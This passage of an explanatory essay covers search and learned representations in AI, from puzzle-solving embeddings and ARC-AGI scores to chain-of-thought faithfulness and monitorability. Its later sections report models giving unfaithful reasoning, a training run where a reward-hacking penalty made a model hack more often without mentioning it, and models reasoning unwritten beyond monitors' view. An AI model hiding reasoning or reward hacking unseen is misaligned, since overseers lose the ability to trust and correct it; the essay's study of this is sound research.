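A network can also learn an embedding in which the distance between two states reflects how many moves apart they are. A solver could then repeatedly step to the neighbouring state closest to the goal. *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning* (Ziarko, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five puzzles: Rubik's Cube, Sokoban, the 15-puzzle (a larger version of the 8-puzzle), Lights Out and Digit Jumper. In Lights Out, pressing a cell switches it and its neighbours on or off, and the aim is to turn every cell off. In Digit Jumper, the player moves around a grid, and the number on each cell sets the length of the next jump.

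The usual training method, called contrastive learning, pulls together the vectors of states from the same sequence of moves and pushes apart those from different sequences. This went wrong in Sokoban because every level has its own walls, so the network could tell sequences apart by their walls alone. It scored nearly 100 per cent on its training task but learned almost nothing about progress towards the goal. Ziarko and colleagues fixed this by also pushing apart states from different times in the same sequence, where the walls are identical.

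With the new embeddings, greedy steps solved all 1,000 scrambled test cubes and nearly all instances of three other puzzles within a limit of 6,000 steps, but the success rate on Sokoban was low. The table gives the average number of moves in greedy solutions.

| Puzzle | New method | Ordinary contrastive learning | Network trained to predict distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubik's Cube | 448.7 | 1,830.3 | No solutions |
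| 15-puzzle | 82.4 | 119.5 | 1,054.3 |

The Cube solutions are very long. An optimal one never needs more than 26 moves, and methods for beginners take about 100. But the Cube has 4.3 × 10¹⁹ configurations, and the training figures from Ziarko and colleagues imply that the network processed at most about one in five billion of them, so it can't have been recalling stored positions. It does rely on similarity, as critics say networks do, but it has learned to treat positions as similar when they are few moves apart, which makes most of the search unnecessary.

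Adding best-first search to the same embeddings made the solver solve fewer cubes. Best-first search keeps a frontier and always extends the state that looks closest to the goal. With a budget of 6,000 states, it solved only 63 per cent of cubes, though its solutions averaged 57 moves. Because the embedding is imperfect, the estimated distance to the goal sometimes has to rise before it can fall. When it rises, best-first search probably goes back to other states that look better and spreads its budget over them, while the greedy solver can only carry on.

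The embedding makes a search tree unnecessary, but "without search" slightly overstates the result. At every step, the greedy solver uses the exact rules to generate all the neighbouring states, scores them and picks one, which is a search one move deep. Ziarko and colleagues also write that all their methods skip states they have already processed.

### Where amortisation should fail

Amortisation works if the network can learn a pattern that replaces the search. Ziarko and colleagues give the example of deciding whether some route through a connected graph uses every edge exactly once. You could try routes one by one, or count the vertices with an odd number of edges, because such a route exists exactly when there are none or two. A representation that stores these counts makes the search unnecessary for every connected graph.

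Most learned shortcuts, unlike this one, only approximate the answer on the kinds of problem the network was trained on. We would therefore expect trouble when a problem is unusual, when a small detail changes the answer, or when a mistake can't be undone. In Sokoban, for example, a box pushed into a corner stays there. On the Cube, the 15-puzzle and Lights Out, the solver can reverse any move, so a bad step only wastes time. Moves in Digit Jumper aren't guaranteed to be reversible, but greedy steps still solved it, so reversibility can't fully explain why greedy steps work.

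Even a very strong Go program can fail badly on unfamiliar problems. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Although amateurs could beat their program, it won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at settings that would normally beat any person. It won mostly by getting KataGo to misjudge large circular groups of stones.

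KataGo used tree search in those games, and more search made the attack less effective but didn't stop it. Tree search can correct a network's mistake only if it reaches positions that reveal the mistake, and here the same network guided the search and scored the positions it reached. The combined system therefore inherits some of the network's blind spots. Exhaustive search would avoid this, but it isn't feasible in Go.

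### Search around a language model

While developing R1, DeepSeek tried to do for language models what AlphaGo Zero did for Go, by using tree search to find better reasoning and then training the model on it. DeepSeek reported this among its unsuccessful attempts. The researchers had the model break its answers into steps, used Monte Carlo tree search to explore them, and trained a second model to judge how promising each partial answer was.

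DeepSeek's search program had two problems. A chess position usually has a few dozen legal moves, but a language model can continue a sentence in a vast number of ways. DeepSeek limited how many continuations the program could add at each point, and the search then tended to settle on mediocre answers. The search also relied at every step on a model that judged partial answers, which was hard to train well. DeepSeek concluded that such a search can improve a model's answers when a good judging model already exists, but that using it to improve the model repeatedly remained a major challenge.

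This was a failure of one method in early 2025, so it doesn't show that language models can't benefit from search. It does show how much search in Go relies on the short list of legal moves and the indisputable winner that the game's rules provide.

#### Proofs

Formal mathematics also has states and operators. In Lean, a state is a list of statements left to prove, and an operator is a command called a tactic. In a proof that *n*² + *n* is always even, for example, a tactic can split the problem into two cases, one for even *n* and one for odd *n*. Lean rejects a tactic that doesn't apply, so an invalid step can't get into the search tree. The solver has to prove both cases of a split, whereas a player choosing a move needs only one that works. The search program keeps track of which cases are still unproved.

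Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combined a network that suggests tactics with a tree search in Lean. It solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, although some took days. The computer-checked proofs of 2026 went much further, but a finished proof doesn't show whether a tree search found it.

AlphaGeometry, a related system, shows what the network adds to the program. Its symbolic engine deduces everything that follows from a diagram, and its language model suggests points and lines to add when the engine gets stuck. *Solving Olympiad Geometry without Human Demonstrations* (Trinh et al., 2024) reports that the engine alone solved 14 of 30 olympiad problems, and the two together solved 25. Without the language model, the engine had no good way to choose which of the endlessly many possible constructions would help.

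#### Planning with embeddings

A search program can also work directly on dense vectors. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, trained a network on more than a million hours of video to predict the embeddings of missing parts. The researchers then used under 62 hours of robot recordings to train a second network to predict how a scene's embedding changes when a robot arm moves.

The robot plans from a picture of the goal. An ordinary program samples hundreds of arm movements, has the network predict the embedding that each would lead to, and measures how far each predicted embedding is from the goal's. It then samples new movements similar to the best ones and repeats this several times. The robot carries out the resulting movement and looks again. It picked up and placed a cup in 80 per cent of attempts and a box in 65 per cent, in laboratories that weren't in its training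 data. For these tasks it needed pictures of intermediate goals as well as the final one.

This is search, because the program generates alternatives, evaluates them and chooses. It isn't very methodical, since it keeps only a rough record of where the good movements were. But representing scenes as vectors didn't prevent the search. The program compares predicted scenes by subtracting one list of numbers from another, and nobody had to define "cup" or "table" for it.

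### A symbolic program on ARC-AGI-2

Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built AlexNot to find out how far a search program gets without a learned network. They tested it on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the coloured-grid puzzles that HRM attempted. No two tasks share a hidden rule, and most now combine two or more rules.

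AlexNot searches for a short program that turns the first grid of each example pair into the second. It keeps many candidate programs, all of which people can read. It varies them and favours those that describe the examples most compactly. It therefore prefers a program that reflects the grid to one that lists the colour of every cell, even if both reproduce the examples exactly. Hand-written pattern detectors guide the search, using simple notions such as movement, counting and sameness.

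It solved 16 of the 120 public test tasks (13.33 per cent), at a cost of about $0.000035 each. Combined with NVARC, a neural solver by a team at NVIDIA, it scored 31.53 per cent on the ARC Prize leaderboard. Case and Danger conclude that neural and symbolic methods are better together than either is alone.

These scores come from different sets of tasks, though. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes three test sets of 120 tasks each. Anyone can study the public set. Scores on the semi-private set determine the live leaderboard, and scores on the private set determine the final ranking.

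| System | What it is | Test set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | Symbolic search, no network | Public | 13.33% |
| NVARC | Neural solver, winner in 2025 | Private | 24.03% |
| AlexNot with NVARC | Both | Contest leaderboard | 31.53% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Language model, July 2026 | Semi-private | 61.4% |
| Fields Model | Contest winner in 2026 | Private | 91.25% |

NVARC's score of 24.03 per cent, from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), is on the private set, so subtracting it from 31.53 doesn't measure what AlexNot added. With 120 tasks, chance can easily move scores in this range by four points. Combining the systems may well have helped, since they work so differently that they probably solve different tasks, but the size of any gain is uncertain.

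Calling NVARC purely neural, as Case and Danger do, is also debatable. NVARC builds on the winning entry from 2024, which generated its answer grids with a depth-first search that dropped branches to which its network gave a low probability.

AlexNot is now far behind the best systems. *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (ARC Prize, 2026) puts that language model's cost at $0.04 per task, over a thousand times AlexNot's but still very low. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the programmer Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model reached 91.25 per cent in the contest that ended in December, and that four teams passed 85 per cent. A network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on the contest's public leaderboard, more than AlexNot and NVARC combined.

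AlexNot shows that symbolic search can solve some unfamiliar puzzles extremely cheaply. It doesn't show that symbolic search is a faster way to reach a high score, and Case and Danger don't recommend going back to purely symbolic AI.

#### Searching for rules with a language model

Several teams have used a language model to propose the candidates in a search like AlexNot's. Berman, in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* (2025), had Grok-4 write instructions for solving a task in plain English. Other copies of the model followed the instructions on the example pairs, and the program kept and developed the instructions that worked best. This scored 29.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, against a previous best of 25 per cent. An earlier version used Python instead of English.

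The method works better here than it would on an essay because the examples act as a goal test. They are a weaker test than Lean, because a wrong rule can fit three examples and fail on the fourth. Using a formal language also doesn't guarantee success. In *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, Trelis describes spending about three months on generating Python solutions and reaching 1.67 per cent. The team then switched to a small recursive network and got 6.67 per cent.

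Many of the best solvers also continue training on each new task's examples before they answer, so not all of the computation is done in advance. This training is a search over weights rather than rules, and it doesn't produce a rule that a person could read.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games that come without rules or goals. A player has to find out what the actions do, and scores higher by using fewer of them. The software around a model makes a surprisingly large difference to how well it does in these games.

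In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models write each game's rules as a program, check it against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan their moves. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33 per cent on the public games by itself and 95.35 per cent with this method. (The first figure matches AlexNot's by coincidence.) The comparison somewhat favours the method, because the team reran low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result.

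Part of the gain may come from memory rather than planning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same model scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories, without any added search program. Newer models show the same effect. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9 per cent when the software preserved its reasoning between moves. Faisal gives corresponding scores of 49.8 and 97.5 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

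This fits the results on the older puzzles, where models returned to positions they had already tried. Outside software seems to help most with keeping a record, which is one of the criteria for methodical search. These models could evidently work out what to do next as long as they didn't lose what they had already found.

### Does a hybrid confirm the critique or answer it?

*How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, published in October 2024 by Knoop and ARC's creator, François Chollet, argued that deep learning would not be enough to beat the ARC contest. Supporters of hybrids can cite AlphaGo, Stockfish and AlphaProof as evidence, since all three pair a network with explicit search. They can also point to savings in data. The researcher Jiayuan Mao told Scientific American that a purely neural system needed 700,000 examples to reach 99 per cent accuracy on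 questions about how objects in a scene relate. Her hybrid, in which a network recognises the objects and a symbolic program reasons about them, needed a tenth as many.

ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra described unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning. Marcus, who had campaigned for symbolic models of the world for nearly a decade, called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He added that nobody outside OpenAI knows how robust the ability is or how the system works.

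The other side can also cite this result. Nobody had to write Astra a vocabulary for each game, as Lenat's team wrote one for common sense, because a system built on learned vectors produced the symbols itself. That is much closer to what Sutton recommends than to what he warns against. AlphaGo Zero also fits his view, because people supplied the rules of Go and a general search procedure, and the network learned to judge positions entirely from play.

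Both sides are partly right because they are defending different premises. Hybrid systems support the first premise, that methodical reasoning benefits from discrete parts a system can store and return to. They count against the second, that dense vectors blend those parts beyond recovery, since a network that had lost them could hardly write down a game's rules or suggest a sensible tactic in Lean. Astra is evidence that a network needs symbols in the sense that the system does better when it writes exact statements and keeps them, but it is evidence against the stronger claim that the system must have a separate symbolic engine built in.

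Attaching a symbolic engine to a network isn't enough. In 2023 Marcus and Lenat asked GPT-3 to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris into Cyc's logical language. The output looked right at first, but one of its statements implied that the date was touching the object. An inference engine would have drawn valid conclusions from that mistaken statement without correcting it.

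## Can people inspect the steps a learned system takes?

While depth-first search explores A, C and E on the small example graph, B waits on its stack. If someone deleted B from the stack, the program would never visit it. Because the program uses the stack to choose where to go next, printing the stack as it runs shows how the search proceeds. A language model's chain of thought also feeds into its next steps, but the text may not affect its answer, and much of the computation may happen in vectors that never become words. The critique's last premise, that people can't read a network's steps, therefore needs testing on both the text and the vectors, separately from how well the model solves problems.

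### Readable, checkable and predictable

A complete and accurate record of every step can still be too long to be useful to a person. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released in November 2026 has 17 million lines. Someone reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish it, and almost three days to finish the later version, which has 76,000 lines. Every step is explicit and symbolic, as critics of neural networks ask. But mathematicians can accept the theorem without reading those steps, because Lean has checked them. They still have to read the statement of the theorem, because Lean would also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

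People who want AI to be legible may want to follow its process, check its results, or predict its behaviour on new inputs, and a system may allow some of these without the others.

| System | Readable process | Checkable result | Predictable system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search on a small graph | Yes | Yes, by following the path | Yes |
| Pocket calculator | Not for most users | Yes, by redoing the sum | Yes |
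| KataGo with tree search | Partly: the tree is readable, but the network's judgements are not | Rarely, because nobody can search Go to the end | No: it misjudges large circular groups |
| Language model writing a Lean proof | Only if its text reflects its reasoning | Yes, by running Lean | No: it may fail on the next theorem |
| Language model giving career advice | Only if its text reflects its reasoning | No | No |

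People often don't need to read a system's steps if they can check its result. If a program confirms that a delivery plan works, it hardly matters how the model found the plan. No such program exists for career advice, so the reasons matter much more. Even when people can read the steps, they may not be able to predict how the system will behave. Anyone could print out KataGo's search trees, but people discovered how badly it handles circular groups only by training a program to attack it.

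### Tests of faithfulness

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines a chain of thought as faithful to the extent that its steps correspond to the reasoning that produced the answer. Researchers can't easily observe that reasoning, so they usually look for behaviour that doesn't fit the written steps.

One way to test whether a model's written reasoning includes the real cause of its answer is to plant a misleading cue in the prompt. Suppose a model chooses option C on 20 of 100 questions, and on 60 of them after the experimenters add "I think it's C, but I'm not sure". The remark must have caused most of the 40 extra choices. If the written reasoning argues for C on its merits and never mentions the remark, it leaves out the real cause. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues that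 found this kind of rationalisation.

Another method is to edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased it. The models often still gave the right answer, which suggests they didn't need the missing or damaged text. The results with inserted mistakes are harder to interpret, because a model that notices and corrects a mistake will also keep its answer.

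Planted cues and edits are both artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* looks for contradictions on ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when the question swaps the rivers. If it gives a plausible argument each time, at least one of the arguments can't justify its answer. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than ordinary models in this study, but not entirely faithful.

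*Lie to Me* (2026) describes a similar result for QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training. But that test used a single multiple-choice exam and only cues that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with the user. Earlier work had found that faithfulness varies with both the task and the model, so no single percentage can describe how far to trust written reasoning in general.

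All these tests also leave the steps themselves unchecked. A model that fails to mention a hint may still have carried out every calculation in its text. To check the steps, researchers need reasoning in which each step is clearly valid or invalid, which is rarely possible in ordinary English.

### Traces that belong to another maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, solved this problem by training networks from scratch on the records of a search program. The program used A\*, a kind of best-first search, to find the shortest route through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. For each cell it could explore next, A\* adds the steps taken from the start and an estimate of the steps remaining, then explores the cell with the lowest total. The estimate is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls.

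Suppose the start is at (1, 3) and the goal at (2, 5). The estimated distance from the start to the goal is 1 + 2 = 3 steps, so the trace begins "create 1 3 c0 c3", which puts the cell on the frontier with 0 steps taken and an estimated 3 remaining. The next line, "close 1 3 c0 c3", removes it from the frontier. If the cell above is free, the program writes "create 1 4 c1 c2". A checking program can replay such a trace and reject it if, for instance, it enters a wall or closes a cell that was never on the frontier.

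Each network had about 380 million parameters and learned from 500,000 mazes. Some networks learned to write the correct trace and then the route. Others learned from the same mazes and routes, but with the traces shuffled, so each maze came with the record of a search through a different maze. The table shows results on new mazes of the kind each network trained on.

| Mazes | Traces in the training data | Mazes solved | Solved mazes with a valid trace |
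|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | – |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Without loops | From other mazes | 83.3% | 0% |
| With loops | Correct | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| With loops | From other mazes | 89.1% | 0% |

Writing a trace made the networks far better at solving mazes, and it helped at least as much when the trace had nothing to do with the maze. Someone who saw such a network write out a search and then give the right route would naturally but wrongly conclude that the search had found the route.

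Reinforcement learning can improve a network's answers while making its traces worse. Valmeekam and colleagues trained the networks further with the method DeepSeek used for R1, rewarding only correct routes. The network trained on correct traces of mazes with loops went from solving 56.2 per cent of mazes to 89.1 per cent, but the share of its solved mazes with a valid trace fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. On mazes without loops, about 98 per cent of traces were still valid.

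The validity figures make the traces look worse than they are, because one bad operation invalidates a whole trace. One test used mazes that needed traces of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, longer than any in training, and only 51.8 per cent of the correct routes came with a valid trace. At five tokens per operation, such a trace has about 850 operations, so one error in every 1,300 operations would produce that figure. Most of these traces could therefore be almost entirely correct. This problem doesn't affect the results with shuffled traces.

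Valmeekam and colleagues also conclude that the length of a trace is a poor guide to how hard the maze is, but their results support this only for unfamiliar kinds of maze. When a network trained on mazes without loops solved new mazes of that kind, the lengths of its traces and of the true A\* traces had a nearly perfect rank correlation of 0.98. Over all the test mazes, the two lengths were almost unrelated.

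#### How meaningless text can help

Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that a trace from the wrong maze can still help because what matters is a consistent pattern in the training data. As they shuffled a larger share of the traces, accuracy first fell, then rose again.

Another possible reason is that the extra tokens give the network more vectors to compute with, as Greenblatt's filler numbers did for Gemini 3 Pro. A network could in principle merge paths in the background while it writes an irrelevant trace. Nobody has shown that these networks do so.

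The experiment shows that text can be useful without being meaningful, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in commercial models. Valmeekam and colleagues got largely consistent results when they trained an existing model with 8 billion parameters on the mazes. But they trained their networks to write irrelevant traces, whereas large models learn mostly from text whose steps are related to the conclusion. When researchers deleted the branch for the chosen move from models' reasoning about four-in-a-row, the models often changed their move, so at least some of that text affected the choice.

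### When a model has to write

Defenders of written reasoning reasonably reply to the tests with hints that a model can copy a hint without writing out any steps, so its text need not mention the hint. When a task is too hard to do in a single pass, the model has to write out intermediate results, so its text should reveal more.

The probes in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* support this. They could often predict the answer early on general knowledge questions, but not on the counting task, where the model needed its written steps.

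The results on shuffled mazes qualify this reply. Networks that wrote nothing solved only 10 per cent of those mazes, so the task was evidently too hard for them without extra tokens, yet the tokens could be meaningless. Any tokens will do if the task requires more parallel work, because that work can happen in their vectors, but irrelevant tokens can't help if it requires more sequential steps than the model has layers. In an ordinary transformer, a result from the last layer can reach the first layer of a later pass only through the choice of token. A long calculation in which every step depends on the one before must therefore leave some trace in the text.

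The words in that trace may not have their usual meanings, since a model could in principle use them as a private code. So far, though, written reasoning has been quite informative. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective for detecting misbehaviour than looking only at its actions and answers.

### Unwritten reasoning in 2026

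The reply also depends on how much a model can do without writing out its steps, and that amount has grown quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had models solve competition mathematics problems without writing any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, and they don't measure how often Astra skips the writing when it is free to write. But an empty or very short chain of thought no longer shows that a model did little reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening.

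OpenAI traces part of the change to ordinary pretraining. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, found that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*),

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a perfect model would have a perplexity of 1.

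Pretraining directly rewards unwritten calculation, because a model has to work out the number after "(4 + 17) × 2 + 7 =" in one pass to predict it. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between how well models predict text and how well they reason without writing out the steps, and argues that all the leading companies should publish both measures. The correlation does not settle whether the link is causal, because newer models tend to be better at everything. But if it is causal, as OpenAI's wording implies, then the main way of improving language models also makes their reasoning harder to inspect. OpenAI cautions that unwritten ability is an imperfect proxy for how hard a model is to monitor.

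OpenAI found that some changes in architecture have the same effect, and outsiders suspect that Astra includes one. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) notes that The Information reported a new technique that may have made Astra's reasoning less transparent, and that OpenAI disputes this. OpenAI does say that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, though not by design. OpenAI's tests, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, found that Astra's text also contains less evidence of misbehaviour than that of earlier models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models' reasoning to keep getting harder to monitor.

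#### A penalty that reached the text

Developers can also make written reasoning less informative by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task as intended.

Under the penalty, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but the share of hacks that it carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who judged the model by its text alone would have thought that the penalty was working. According to Google's safety report, quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, features of the solutions that suggest hacking also became 26 per cent more common. If hacks increased by the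 same proportion, every 100 hacks became 126, and the unmentioned ones increased from about 11 to 46.

Google also did a comparable run in which the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant there, so the penalty probably caused the drop in the other run. The comparison run was small and didn't contribute to any released model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger ones. Still, the effect makes sense, because leaving out a sentence is a much smaller change for a model than learning to solve the task honestly, and it avoids some of the same penalty.

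Training can also make a model's written reasoning more informative. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that contains information about their output, which helps a reader predict what they will do. The method made reasoning more informative in all three models they tested whose reasoning had become less informative for various reasons. In models with undamaged reasoning, the text became more relevant to the final answer. But a reader can predict an answer from text that doesn't explain it, such as "I will choose B."

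### From Dallas to Austin

If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, people will have to read more of it from the vectors. The example researchers understand best is the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", from the section on planning. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" immediately, and the answer alone doesn't show whether the model first identified the state as Texas.

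Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, investigated this with an attribution graph. They started from the more readable substitute model that they also used for rhymes. For a given prompt, they listed the active features, calculated how much each one contributed to the others and to the output, removed those that contributed little, and grouped related features by hand. In the graph for this prompt, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate a group that makes the model more likely to name some capital. The "Texas" features and this group together make "Austin" more likely.

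The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed one group at a time in Claude itself:

- Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected the group that favours naming a capital. Claude now named the capitals of other states.
- Suppressing "capital" weakened the capital group but hardly affected "Texas".
- Suppressing the capital group made Claude complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

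The researchers then changed the intermediate step. While Claude processed the question about Dallas, they replaced its "Texas" features with the California features from a prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento". If Claude had only remembered a sentence containing Dallas and Austin, changing the state should not have produced the capital of California. So Claude does use the state to find the capital, but it doesn't rely on this alone, because the graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas.

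This is among the strongest evidence available on a model's internal steps, because a prediction about the mechanism led to an intervention that changed the answer in a specific way. The finding also seems to hold beyond Claude, since *ADAG* (2026) cites very similar steps in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

#### How much of the model this explains

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Even in those cases, they write, their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, so the figure doesn't mean they can explain a quarter of what Claude does. They also say that their published examples are a biased sample because they come from the successes.

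Some of the gaps come from the method itself. The substitute doesn't reproduce Claude's activations exactly, so each graph contains "error nodes" that represent the difference, and nobody can interpret them. The graphs also take Claude's attention patterns as given, so they can show what information moved from one token to another, but not why attention moved it. This is a serious omission for search, because the network in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* uses attention to find an untried branch and determine when to backtrack.

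The Dallas example also has just two steps and no alternatives to compare. The Sokoban network remains the best example of people reading a search from activations, and its memory has the same layout as the board, which made this much easier. Nobody has yet read a comparable search, with branches and dead ends, from the vectors of a large language model.

Interpreting a graph by hand also takes a lot of work. *ADAG* groups features automatically and uses a language model to describe the groups, which should let people study many more prompts. But each attribution graph explains only one output token, so a chain of thought with 10,000 tokens would need 10,000 graphs. Even if every graph were complete and correct, people would need other software to select which ones to read.
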